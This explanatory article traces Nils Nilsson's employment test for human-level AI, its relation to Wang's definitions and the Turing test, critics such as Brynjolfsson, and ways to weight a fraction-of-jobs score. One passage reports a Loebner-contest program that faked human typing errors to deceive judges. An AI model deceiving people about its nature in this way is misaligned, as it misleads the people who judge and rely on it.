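# The employment test and other challenge problems for measuring progress toward human-level AI

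## What does it mean to define AI by the problems a machine can solve?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of research that tries to build machines able to do what people need intelligence to do. Its researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. One old answer is a capability definition, which identifies a system's intelligence with the set of problems the system can solve, regardless of how it works inside. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, gave a short version in 1985 when he wrote that intelligence usually means "the ability to solve hard problems".

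Defining AI by the problems a machine can solve is appealing partly because it resembles how we judge people. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019), a survey of rival definitions, grants that people judge one another's intelligence by the problems they can solve. They don't need to examine anyone's brain to do so. A capability definition also suits anyone who wants AI mainly for its uses, and it could provide a way to measure progress, since one could list the problems and count how many a machine can solve. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar measure, the employment test, which tracks the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably.

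Wang argues that AI researchers choose a definition of AI whether they mean to or not. He distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word (for AI, roughly "what AI researchers do"), from a working definition, which fixes what a project is trying to build. He borrows four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a working definition should stay close to ordinary usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. The capability definition is simple, but how sharp its boundary is depends on someone writing down the problems.

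### Five definitions and one delivery route

Wang sorts definitions of AI by the part of human mental life that a machine has to share. In his notation, an agent, human or machine, receives a sequence of inputs, or percepts, $P = \langle p_0, \dots, p_t \rangle$ over some period. It passes through a sequence of internal states $S$ and produces a sequence of outputs, or actions, $A$. Lowercase letters stand for single items, so $p_3$ is the percept at moment 3. A human is then $H = \langle P_H, S_H, A_H \rangle$ and a computer is $C = \langle P_C, S_C, A_C \rangle$. Each definition of AI gives a different meaning to $C \approx H$, "the computer is similar to the human".

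Suppose a dispatcher at a courier firm receives thirty addresses one morning and decides in what order a van should visit them. A program does the same work at another depot. In both cases, the percepts are the addresses and a later report that a bridge has closed, and the actions are the original order of stops and the revised one. The dispatcher's internal states are whatever goes on in the brain, including vague memories of Friday traffic, and the program's are the contents of its memory as it runs.

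The table lists Wang's five conditions. Its last column shows the evidence that supporters of each definition look to, based on his later paper, *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

| Definition by | What has to match | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | $P_C \approx P_H$, $S_C \approx S_H$, $A_C \approx A_H$ | Likeness to the human brain |
| Behaviour | $P_C \approx P_H$, $A_C \approx A_H$ | Conversation that judges cannot tell from a person's |
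| Capability | For some moments $i$ and $j$: $p^C_i \approx p^H_j$ and $a^C_i \approx a^H_j$ | Success at hard problems and on benchmark datasets |
| Function | $a^C_i = f_C(p^C_i)$, $a^H_j = f_H(p^H_j)$, $f_C \approx f_H$ | A checklist of desired abilities |
| Principle | $A_C = F_C(P_C)$, $A_H = F_H(P_H)$, $F_C \approx F_H$ | Agreement with a general rule, usually one of rational choice |

Defining AI by structure sets the most demanding standard. The program would have to reach the dispatcher's route by passing through states that correspond to those of the dispatcher's brain, which in practice means simulating the brain. A definition by behaviour allows any mechanism, provided that all of the program's output matches the dispatcher's. The program would still have to hesitate for twenty minutes, favour the ring road and forget a parcel once a month, as the dispatcher does.

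The capability definition drops far more requirements. It requires only that the program receive, at some moment $i$, a problem similar to one the dispatcher receives at some moment $j$, and return a similar solution. The two moments can differ, so the program might get a list on Tuesday that the dispatcher got last spring. The program still qualifies if it finds its route in half a second by comparing millions of orderings, which no dispatcher could do, and even if it is useless for anything else.

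For brevity, Wang's formula represents a whole problem as one percept and a whole solution as one action. Read literally, the condition is then very weak, because a single shared problem satisfies it. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild would meet it by giving the same answer to seven times eight. A capability definition therefore depends on its list of problems, and Wang objects that its defenders have no good way to decide which problems belong on it. The sign ≈ also requires a judgement about what counts as similar. Two good routes through the same thirty addresses may share hardly any streets, so "similar" has to mean something like "as good for the purpose".

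A definition by function resembles the capability definition, but it compares the rule $f$ that turns a problem into a solution. The dispatcher in Lyon and the program in Osaka are alike if both can turn any list of stops into a short route, even if they never see the same address. Most AI textbooks are organized by function, with a chapter each for search, planning, learning and so on. A definition by principle compares a broader rule, $F$, which maps everything an agent has ever taken in to everything it does. Under this definition, the program need not plan deliveries. It could run a warehouse, as long as it draws on its experience the way the dispatcher does, getting better with practice and coping with disruptions, as the dispatcher does when a bridge closes. Wang's own definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", is of this type.

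Wang thinks that research based on these five definitions would not lead to the same result. A perfect simulation of a brain would not necessarily behave like a person, since human behaviour also depends on a person's body and experience, and a better route planner would not bring researchers closer to a model of the brain. The choice of definition also determines whether machines could become more intelligent than people. If intelligence is defined by capability, Wang considers this possible and perhaps inevitable, because the set of problems that machines can solve keeps growing while the set that people can solve stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a principle, he sees no higher level for machines to reach. A machine that worked by the principle might outdo people at particular problems, but it would work in a way they already understood.

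### The Turing test and its faults

The most famous test of machine intelligence belongs with the behavioural definitions. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) declined to define "machine" and "think" by common usage, because that would mean settling the question "Can machines think?" by opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, exchange written messages with an interrogator, and each tries to pass for the woman. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as when the players were a man and a woman. In the version usually used now, a person and a machine each try to pass for human. The 70 per cent that some accounts give as the pass mark comes from a separate forecast Turing made about machines around the year 2000, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who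 are you?*.

Turing himself saw that a machine might fail his imitation game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does. A man pretending to be a machine would likewise fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it would not matter if a machine did play the game well. The game can therefore provide evidence that a machine thinks, but little evidence that it doesn't.

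That asymmetry matters for measuring progress, and by the 1990s several researchers had grown frustrated with the Turing test. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (Whitby, 1997) argues that the test is all or nothing, so it gives no idea of what partial success would look like, and that it offers no direct indication of how to succeed.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made the complaint about partial credit more exact. A man who seemed unfeminine in only a tenth of what he said would almost always lose Turing's original game, so the score hardly distinguishes a nearly convincing player from a hopeless one. They also thought the game was a badly designed experiment because it succeeds by detecting no difference, which psychology students learn early to avoid. If the interrogator can't tell the players apart, the machine may be intelligent,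 or the interrogator may have asked poor questions, since the rules don't require the interrogator to be skilled.

Hayes and Ford also objected to the Turing test's goal, because a machine must hide whatever it does better than people in order to win. They mentioned a contestant in the Loebner competition, a public Turing test, that deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at human speed. They wrote that such a contest rewards "an artificial con artist", and compared it to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Inventors made progress with flight once they stopped copying birds and worked on lift, stability and control as separate problems, using whatever methods worked. Whitby drew the same comparison. It supports judging machines by what they accomplish, and so favours a capability definition over a behavioural one, though neither Whitby nor Hayes and Ford offered a scoring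 system to replace the test.

Machines have now passed the Turing test, which Whitby expected would never happen. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 284 people play 1,023 five-minute games in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at once. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. In fifteen-minute games, they picked its successor, GPT-5, 59 per cent of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, but it passed there too. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 could not decide. Researchers have begun to look for harder versions of the test. Wellyanto and colleagues, for example, ask whether a machine can pass for a particular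 person among that person's friends.

These experiments answer some of the old complaints. With enough games, the test gives a graded score, the share of games a machine wins. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that their interrogators could detect an unconvincing machine. They could, as ELIZA won only 23 per cent of its games.

A machine's win rate in the Turing test is a poor measure of the problems it can solve. GPT-4o, a language model that can write computer programs and translate between languages, won 21 per cent of its games when given only brief instructions, level with ELIZA. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent with similar instructions and 73 per cent when told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, although its abilities were the same in both cases. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games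 and made small talk in 61 per cent. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, and Segersven and Henttonen treat it as a probe of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. An employer would learn very little from these scores about whether a machine could plan thirty stops.

### Tasks, jobs and batteries

Wang observes that almost every school of AI ends up giving its systems tasks to accomplish, and that the schools disagree over which tasks and how many. In place of the test, some researchers use a single challenge problem, a task set publicly to steer research and show progress. A well-known example is robot soccer, in which teams of robots play matches against each other. Others prefer a battery, a set of different tests whose results they report either as a profile with one entry per test or as a single score. Wang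 compares the single score to the scoring of all-round athletes. A single score is convenient, but it requires deciding how much each test should count, and it can hide a score of zero on one test.

A job, or occupation, is what an employer or client pays a person to do, and a task is one of the activities that make it up. Planning routes is one of a dispatcher's tasks. Others might be telling a customer why a parcel is late, finding a replacement when a driver calls in sick, and noticing that two labels have been swapped. Even if a program plans better routes than any dispatcher, the firm may still need a dispatcher for the other tasks. The number of tasks that machines can do can therefore rise for a long time before the number of jobs they can do increases.

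By 2005, several researchers, including Minsky and Nilsson, had adopted the term "human-level AI", which Wang notes has no commonly accepted definition. Nilsson uses it to mean machines that can do most of what people do, including paid work. This definition sets a standard for what a machine can accomplish but not how, so a machine could meet it without conversing like a person or having a memory that works like a person's. The term also does not imply that a machine's abilities equal people's in every area. A machine might be far better than people at arithmetic and route planning and still fall short of human level because it could not do most of the other things people do for a living.

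## What did Nilsson propose, and how was it received?

Nils Nilsson worked on search, planning and robots from the 1960s, first at the research institute SRI and then at Stanford University. He introduced the employment test in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", an article in the Winter 2005 issue of *AI Magazine*. In it he proposed a way to measure progress and argued for building a particular kind of machine. People who took up the test often kept only one of these ideas.

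### The 2005 article

Nilsson's argument rests on the claim that if researchers achieved human-level AI, they would be able to automate most of the tasks that people do for pay. This follows almost directly from his definition of human-level AI. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) later used Nilsson's claim to state the goal of their own research in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*.

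Human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid tasks, but machines might also come to do most paid tasks without any single machine being at human level. Thousands of special-purpose programs, each able to solve only one kind of problem, could divide the work among them. Nilsson did not want researchers to take this approach, and he argued separately for another.

Nilsson offered the test as a replacement for Turing's. To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. No program came close in 2005, so he added a measure of progress, "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, reprinted the passage with his list of examples. Because the fraction rises as machines become able to do more jobs, it provides the partial credit that Whitby, and Hayes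 and Ford, had found missing from the Turing test.

Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, an online list of job classifications. He printed 22 of them. Eight are mainly manual:

- maid and housekeeping cleaner
- roofer's helper
- farm, greenhouse or nursery worker
- dishwasher
- home health aide
- small engine repairer
- engine and other machine assembler
- hand packer and packager

Six of the jobs are mostly desk work: financial examiner, computer programmer, procurement and sales engineer, paralegal, proofreader and geographer. The remaining eight involve dealing with the public or looking after a place: meeting and convention planner, receptionist, library assistant, lodging manager, tour guide and escort, security guard, retail salesperson, and marriage and family counsellor.

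A program without a body could score at most 64 per cent, or 14 of the 22 jobs, however well it wrote and reasoned. The 22 jobs were only a sample. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, Nilsson (2008) showed the same 22 and put the full number at more than 1,500.

Nilsson's standard is loosely defined. His opening claim is about most of the tasks people do for pay, while the test is about jobs and sets no pass mark below all of them. In a later interview about when machines would reach roughly human level, he set the mark at around 80 per cent of jobs and gave even odds of reaching it by 2050. He also raised the required quality from acceptable work to work at least as good as people's. Anyone who wants to use the fraction of jobs as a measure has to choose an acceptability threshold, the quality at which an employer would take the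 machine's work in place of a competent worker's.

Nilsson changed one part of the test within the article itself. As Luke Muehlhauser noted in *What is AGI?* (2013), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nilsson first asked whether programs could perform people's jobs, then added that the jobs need not actually have been automated. It was enough to have "the capability to automate them". One of his reasons was that many jobs would disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. We can't judge what machines can do from jobs that vanish because customers stopped wanting the product, or from jobs that people keep because they are cheaper than the machine or because customers prefer them.

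Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that the test was far too hard and that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and pointed out that people do every job on the list. This is a fair reply to a researcher who uses the term but is reluctant to accept what it implies. However, it doesn't distinguish between what people can do collectively and what any one person can do, since hardly anyone could work as a geographer, repair engines, counsel couples and run a hotel.

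Muehlhauser called the test a bit "unfair" for this reason. He thought that many unusually able people could meet the standard for nearly every job if they had a lifetime to train for each. A machine that thinks fast and never sleeps could finish the same training much sooner. On this view, a machine and a person share the ability to learn any of the jobs, and the machine knows all of them at once because it learns faster. This is close to the second idea in Nilsson's article.

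### One system that can learn the jobs

Nilsson argued for a general, educable system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. He did not want researchers to raise the score by writing a separate program for each occupation. The system would start with "minimal, although extensive" built-in abilities, which had to include the ability to improve by learning.

The courier firm's route planner is a special-purpose program. If the firm also wants a machine to calm angry customers, it has to buy or build a second program, and a third to find replacement drivers. An educable system would start with no knowledge of courier work. The staff would explain the work, let it try, and correct it, as they would with a new employee. If the firm later needed help with its accounts, they could teach it that too.

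Adams and colleagues gave the real example of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To adapt its technology for insurance or call-centre support, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it, and people would have had to score new data. Adams and colleagues compared this to operating on a person's brain each time the person faced a new kind of task.

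Nilsson's "minimal, although extensive" starting system would have very little of what a trained adult knows, but it would need far more than an empty memory and a learning rule. *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project* quotes John McCarthy, another founder of the field, making a similar point about children. He thought that children are very likely born ready to interpret what they see as objects that still exist when out of sight, and that they may also be born expecting objects to move continuously. A child who had to discover such things from raw sensation would have a much harder time learning anything else.

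Nilsson had held a version of this view for at least a decade. In the abstract of *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) wrote that the field had begun by trying to build programs with people's general problem-solving abilities, and had then shifted to "performance programs", each highly competent in one narrow area. He believed that a shift back was beginning. The new general programs would use the narrow ones as tools, as people do, rather than replace them. In his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) recalled that he had called such systems "habile". A habile system working as a dispatcher, for example, would learn to use a route-planning program rather than plan routes from first principles.

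The history also suggests why so few people were working this way. When Nilsson proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors would ask what the robot was going to do, and they seldom liked the answer "general purpose." A sponsor with a particular problem had good reason to pay for a program that solved it.

Nilsson went back to older proposals for the method of teaching. Turing had suggested in 1950 that researchers write a program to simulate a child's mind and then educate it. In 1961 Minsky argued that a learning system could not handle very hard problems unless it first worked through a graded sequence of easier ones, building at each step on methods from the last. The only alternatives he saw were to give the system advanced resources at the start or to rely on something like evolution's vast search. Nilsson thought Minsky was exactly right. He wrote that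 researchers had tried both alternatives and had produced useful tools but no human-level AI.

He also liked the roboticist Rodney Brooks's list of abilities that machines still lacked and that might support such an education: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. In 1996 Nilsson had turned the idea into his own challenge problem, a robot that would run errands in an ordinary office building. It had to learn chores its programmers had not foreseen and go a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming.

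By 2008 he was presenting the approach more cautiously, at least to students. In his lecture slides, he listed "educating" simple, childlike programs as one of six things AI had tried, alongside imitating the brain and simulating evolution, and said we would have to wait and see which would succeed. Another slide, credited to his colleague Peter Hart, plots AI's progress as an age. The age falls from 40, for a medical diagnostician, to 20, for a hot-rod driver in 2005, and then to ten, for a child at some unknown later date. Machines had managed some of the work of trained adults well before they could do what any child can, which is the reverse of how people learn.

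On Nilsson's measure, a collection of 1,500 special-purpose programs, one for each entry in the Job Bank, would score as high as a single educable system that had learned all the jobs.

### How other researchers took up the test

The clearest endorsement came from people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for roughly what Nilsson called human-level AI. Adams and his eleven co-authors developed their article from a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, where they tried to draft a roadmap for the field. They wrote that a comprehensive and fine-grained measure of AGI was practically impossible because human intelligence varies so much. The best they could agree on was "a pragmatic, high-level goal", for which they quoted Nilsson.

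The passage they quoted includes the claim about paid tasks and the argument for educable systems, but not the fraction. They wanted a goal, and they used a set of scenarios based on stages of child development to mark progress toward it. Their first requirement for an AGI is that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram it, which restates Nilsson's idea of educable systems.

Commentators at the Foresight Institute thought the test, which they called the "Nilsson Test", would be very hard to pass. They noted that one job on the list, housekeeping cleaner, already included a well-known robot challenge, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. In the institute's *AI: how close are we?*, they judged that no existing robot could come close to making the coffee, "much less the full Nilsson Test".

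Muehlhauser set out four possible definitions of AGI in what seemed to him increasing order of difficulty: a demanding form of the Turing test, the coffee test, a robot that earns a university degree, and the employment test. He leaned toward the employment test but expected to choose a new definition within twenty years. He also suggested making the test more exact by drawing up an official list of economically important jobs and writing a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. Machines would then sit the exams. This would be cheaper than putting machines into real jobs, though an exam covers only part of a driver's work.

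Brooks later made a similar proposal on a smaller scale. He thought it unclear what a machine must do to count as generally intelligent, so he picked two working roles and asked what research each would require. He admitted he could just as well have picked others. Two roles are much easier to study closely than 1,500, but they can't show how much of human work machines can do.

Hayes and Ford rejected the goal of human-level AI. They argued that AI programs could already outdo people in many areas, which made human level in some ways too modest an aim, and that there was no shortage of humans. Nilsson answered in his history that many human skills remained beyond machines. He expected researchers to keep trying to automate them because employers would always be tempted by something cheaper than a human worker, and scientists would go on building models of the brain to understand it. These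 are good reasons to expect the work to continue, but they don't show that it should, which was part of what Hayes and Ford were asking.

### The one-job version

Many readers have probably seen a much weaker version of the test, in which a machine "performs an economically important job at least as well as humans". This wording was in Wikipedia's entry *Artificial general intelligence* by May 2024 and also appears in a February 2026 copy. It may come from Muehlhauser's post, which joined pieces of Nilsson's text with Muehlhauser's own connecting words. The version in the post required the potential to automate "economically important jobs", in the plural, while Wikipedia's mentions only one job.

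That small change produces a different test. A machine that could do one job from America's Job Bank would pass Wikipedia's version but score less than 0.1 per cent on Nilsson's measure. The one-job version is also all or nothing, a fault Nilsson had fixed by using a fraction. And since a single job is enough, a special-purpose program can pass, although Nilsson had argued against aiming for such programs.

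The one-job version is stricter in one respect, because the machine must match human workers, while Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. Even so, machines would have passed it before anyone set out to build human-level AI. Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories and armies employed people known as computers to do long calculations by hand, and electronic machines were outperforming them before the field of AI had a name. Nilsson clearly did not think that automating one job was enough to pass his test. In an undated later essay, *The Future of Work*, he observed that automation had already affected assembly-line workers, postal employees and bank tellers, and he still described human-level AI as a goal that researchers were pursuing.

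Whether AI has passed "the employment test" depends heavily on which of the two versions is used. A claim that it has may be true of the encyclopedia's version but offer almost no evidence that AI has passed Nilsson's.

### The end of toil and the Turing Trap

Long before he proposed the employment test, Nilsson (1984) asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* whether machines that could reason, judge and perceive would reduce the need for human toil and so cause unemployment. He expected that they would, because machines could also do the new work that AI created. Others compared AI to mechanical engineering and electronics, which had raised productivity without ending employment. Nilsson thought people should welcome the reduced need for work, since most would rather do something other than their present jobs. The difficulty was finding another way to provide them with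 an income.

In 2010 Nilsson was still fairly hopeful. He wrote that total output would probably rise and that society would need to find ways to give its members a just share. He borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson, who pictured tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground and a rising sea of tasks that machines do best. As the water rises, machines take over some of the tasks people used to do, but the tasks still above water become more valuable because cheap machine work complements them. Hanson thought the water might eventually cover everything, in which case most people could no longer live on their wages.

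The Foresight Institute took comfort in the economic principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as their relative strengths differ. It therefore suggested building robots whose strengths are unlike ours. But the principle only implies that people would have something worth trading. It doesn't guarantee a minimum price for their work, and Hanson worried that machines would do almost every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

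Nilsson sounded much less cheerful in *The Future of Work*. He now expected lasting unemployment, especially among people with little education, and thought it would reach some lawyers and radiologists too. He wrote that businesses would "not hesitate" to replace workers with cheaper machines. He expected the country as a whole to be richer, but asked who would be able to buy the goods. His suggestions included a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose earnings are low, and giving all citizens stock so that they would collect dividends from the machines. He wondered whether an outdated political system would prevent such changes.

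Brynjolfsson (2022), an economist at Stanford, thinks the goal itself is the source of the problem. In an essay that quotes Nilsson's claim about paid tasks, he distinguishes machines that automate labour from machines that augment it by letting people do things they could not do before. He argues that augmented workers are still needed, so they can bargain for a share of what they help to produce. If machines can replace them, they lose that leverage, and wealth and power pass to those who control the technology. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap because people without power would have no way to improve their position.

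He grants that a fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely. But in the version of the essay published by his Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2022), he warns that those who received a share would depend on the decisions of whoever controlled the machines. Recipients would be in a weak position to object if the payments shrank or stopped.

Brynjolfsson also believes that the ambition to match people pulls research in the wrong direction. Nilsson had contrasted "strong AI", which aims to automate everything people can do, with "weak AI", which aims to help them, and Brynjolfsson suspects that the labels helped draw talented researchers to the first. In *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024), he argued that technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all have misaligned incentives. Many technologists find it inspiring to equal a person at chess or to build a hand as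 dexterous as ours. Yet he pointed out that most of the rise in living standards has come from new goods and services, such as the iPhone, rather than from cheaper versions of old ones.

This criticism applies directly to the employment test. The test counts only jobs that people already do, so a machine that did something no worker had ever done would add nothing to the fraction. A laboratory trying to raise the fraction would have a reason to automate a paralegal's work, but no reason to invent a tool that made paralegals more useful.

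It is harder to say how much the goal of human-level AI had steered research. Nilsson complained in 2008 that little work was being done toward it. His history describes much work on "smart tools" for doctors, scientists and engineers, which resemble the help for workers that Brynjolfsson favours. Researchers at that time seem to have been drawn more to narrow, useful applications than to replacing everyone. The argument about bargaining power doesn't depend on this history, however, since it would hold for machines that reached human level by any route.

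Nilsson and Brynjolfsson agree that automation would make society richer and that the market alone would not share the gains fairly. They differ over whether people could correct this afterwards. Nilsson treated distribution as a problem for politics to solve once the wealth existed. Brynjolfsson argues that by then workers may have lost the influence they would need to solve it. Stock ownership comes closest of Nilsson's remedies to meeting this objection, because a citizen who owns part of the machines has a legal claim on their output and does not rely on anyone's generosity. But people would have the best chance of winning such a claim while employers still needed their labour.

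## How would the fraction of jobs be calculated?

Nilsson wanted to track the fraction of jobs that machines can perform acceptably, but he gave no formula for it. A simple one is

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of jobs on the list, and $w_i$ is the weight of job $i$. The term $a_i$ is 1 if a machine can do job $i$ acceptably and 0 if no machine can. The numerator adds up the weights of the jobs machines can do, and the denominator adds up all the weights. $F$ therefore runs from 0, when machines can do none of the jobs, to 1, when they can do all. The formula allows a different machine for each job.

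Anyone calculating the fraction has to choose the list of jobs, their weights, the threshold for acceptable performance, and the maximum cost of the machine's work. Nilsson offered a sample list of jobs but did not specify the rest. Each choice can change the score a great deal.

### The list and the weights

The simplest choice is to give every job title a weight of 1. The score is then the fraction of listed titles that machines can handle, which is closest to Nilsson's wording. But this score depends on how finely the list divides up work, and lists that cover much the same work differ in length. Nilsson's source, America's Job Bank, had more than 1,500 entries. Lightcast, a company that sells labour-market data, describes an American government classification with 1,016 titles. These subdivide 867 occupational codes, which are grouped into 459 broad occupations.

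The divisions are also uneven. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the official American survey of employers, covers about 830 occupations. It divides college and university teaching into 37 titles, mostly by subject, so history teachers and geography teachers count separately. Home health aides, who are on Nilsson's list, share a single title with personal care aides. If every title counts equally, a machine that could teach at a college would gain about 4.5 per cent of the total score, while one that could care for people at home would gain about 0.1 per cent. Yet there are 4.3 million care aides, about three times as many as college teachers.

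*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that an occupation combines jobs with different mixes of tasks. Even within a narrow occupation such as security guard, a machine might guard a warehouse by watching its cameras but be no use at the door of a nightclub. Someone calculating the fraction could split the occupation in two or let $a_i$ be the share of guard jobs the machine can do.

If each title is weighted by its number of workers, the score becomes the share of workers whose jobs a machine could do. Weighting solves most of the problem of uneven divisions, because splitting an occupation in two also splits its weight. However, it gives a few very large occupations a large effect on the score. Care aides, retail salespersons, and fast food and counter workers are only three of the 830 titles but make up almost 8 per cent of the workers in the survey.

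One could also weight each job title by its total wages, which gives the share of pay that goes to work that machines could do. This reduces the influence of large, low-paid occupations. Care aides, for example, make up 2.8 per cent of workers but receive about 1.4 per cent of wages. Wages partly reflect what employers value, but they also depend on licensing rules, bargaining power and how many people want the job, so a high wage is weak evidence that a job requires more intelligence.

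However jobs are weighted, the official figures have gaps because the survey behind them leaves out the self-employed, people who work for private households, unpaid family workers and most of agriculture. It therefore misses many of the farm workers and domestic cleaners who do jobs on Nilsson's list.

### Five jobs from Nilsson's list

The table below gives official American figures for May 2025 for five of Nilsson's jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now calls his marriage and family counsellors "therapists". Total wages are the number of workers multiplied by their mean annual wage. The last column gives invented figures for the share of a machine's work that competent judges would accept.

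| Job | Workers | Mean annual wage | Total wages | Work accepted (invented) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer programmer | 92,230 | $105,170 | $9.7 billion | 96% |
| Geographer | 1,400 | $102,350 | $0.1 billion | 91% |
| Marriage and family therapist | 66,740 | $76,960 | $5.1 billion | 82% |
| Maid and housekeeping cleaner | 860,670 | $37,080 | $31.9 billion | 55% |
| Security guard | 1,283,470 | $42,470 | $54.5 billion | 30% |

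Suppose that a machine can do a job acceptably if judges would accept at least 80 per cent of its work. It then passes as a programmer, a geographer and a therapist, and fails as a cleaner and a guard. With equal weights, its score is

$$F = \frac{1+1+1+0+0}{5} = 60\%$$

Weighting by workers gives a very different result:

$$F = \frac{92{,}230 + 1{,}400 + 66{,}740}{2{,}304{,}510} \approx 7.0\%$$

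With total wages as weights, the same machine scores about 14.8 per cent. A journalist could truthfully report that it can do most of these jobs, or that it can do the jobs of one worker in fourteen.

The choice of weights can also reverse the ranking of two machines. A robot that could do only the security guard's job would score 20 per cent with equal weights, well behind the first machine. It would be far ahead with a score of 56 per cent if jobs were weighted by workers, or 54 per cent if they were weighted by wages.

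The wage-weighted figures are approximate. The survey counts each part-time worker as one worker, and for most jobs it calculates annual pay as if everyone worked 2,080 hours a year. Multiplying the number of workers by annual pay therefore overstates total wages in occupations with many part-timers.

Nilsson wanted to track what machines can do, and for that purpose equal weights seem better if the job titles are roughly similar in breadth. The difficulty of building a machine that cleans hotel rooms does not depend on how many people clean them. Someone worried about unemployment would have more reason to weight jobs by number of workers. Publishing the results for each job would let readers apply the weights that suit their question.

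### How good is acceptable?

The 80 per cent pass mark in the example was arbitrary. The next table shows how the same hypothetical machine would score under other rules.

| Rule | Equal weights | Weighted by workers | Weighted by wages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judges accept at least 80% of the work | 60% | 7.0% | 14.8% |
| At least 90% | 40% | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| At least 95% | 20% | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Partial credit, with no pass mark | 71% | 44% | 47% |

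In the last row, the share of accepted work replaces the 0 or 1 in the formula, so the machine scores 0.3 as a guard and 0.55 as a cleaner. This raises its worker-weighted score from 7 to 44 per cent, almost entirely because of two jobs it does badly. Partial credit would let researchers see improvement before a machine crosses the threshold. But the result is no longer a fraction of jobs, because no firm would want a guard whose work was acceptable on only three shifts out of ten.

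It is also hard to decide how good a machine's work must be to count. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) describes a scenario in which machines replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If those haircuts don't count as acceptable, machines could take every hairdressing job and still score zero for hairdressing. If they do count, someone has to decide how much worse a haircut can be and still be acceptable.

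A test that counted any product buyers prefer to a person's would be too easy to pass, since many ordinary machines already make such products. AI Impacts thinks that requiring machines to replace people in every economically useful skill would be too strict, because a few diners might always prefer a human waiter, and that preference would make little practical difference.

Surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022 used a stricter standard than Nilsson's. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The surveys asked experts to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Nilsson required only acceptable work, so a machine could do a job well enough for his test and still fall short of the surveys' definition.

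One practical approach would be to mix the machine's work with that of competent people and have judges assess it without knowing who did what. The machine would pass if the judges accepted its work at least as often as the people's. This allows for human error but doesn't fully account for how serious the errors are. A proofreader who misses one comma in a hundred may be excellent, but an aide who gives one patient in a hundred the wrong medicine is dangerous. Some jobs would need a separate limit on serious errors.

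To count toward Nilsson's fraction, a machine must also do the work unaided, so the judges should see its output before anyone has corrected it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a spectrum from partial to full automation and identifies many tasks in which workers still guide or refine the machine's output. If a paralegal corrects a machine's draft, a lawyer will probably accept it more often, but the firm still needs the paralegal.

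### At any cost, or at human cost?

AI Impacts distinguishes a machine that can reproduce what a person does at any cost from one that can do so at human cost. It asks whether a system that needed ten billion dollars a year to do what one person does would count as human-level. The formula can accommodate either meaning if we spell out when a job counts:

$$a_i = 1 \text{ if } q_i \ge \theta_i \text{ and } c_i \le k h_i; \quad \text{otherwise } a_i = 0$$

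Here $q_i$ is the quality of the machine's work on job $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the acceptability threshold for that job. $c_i$ is the machine's cost, and $h_i$ is the cost of having a person do the same amount of work. If $k = 1$, the machine must cost no more than the person, but dropping the second condition removes any limit on its cost.

Suppose that the invented machine needs $300,000 worth of computing a year to do one therapist's work. If cost is ignored, its score with equal weights stays at 60 per cent. If the machine must cost no more than a human worker, the therapist's job no longer counts and the score falls to 40 per cent. A therapist costs an employer more than the $76,960 in the table, because the official wage figures exclude benefits and overtime, but still far less than $300,000.

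Nilsson's phrase "the capability to automate" jobs fits the first meaning better. That meaning is also better for measuring technical progress, since a machine doesn't become less able when electricity gets more expensive. AI Impacts recommends human cost for questions about employment and economic growth. A score at human cost can rise because computing gets cheaper or wages go up, and it can differ between two countries that have the same machines.

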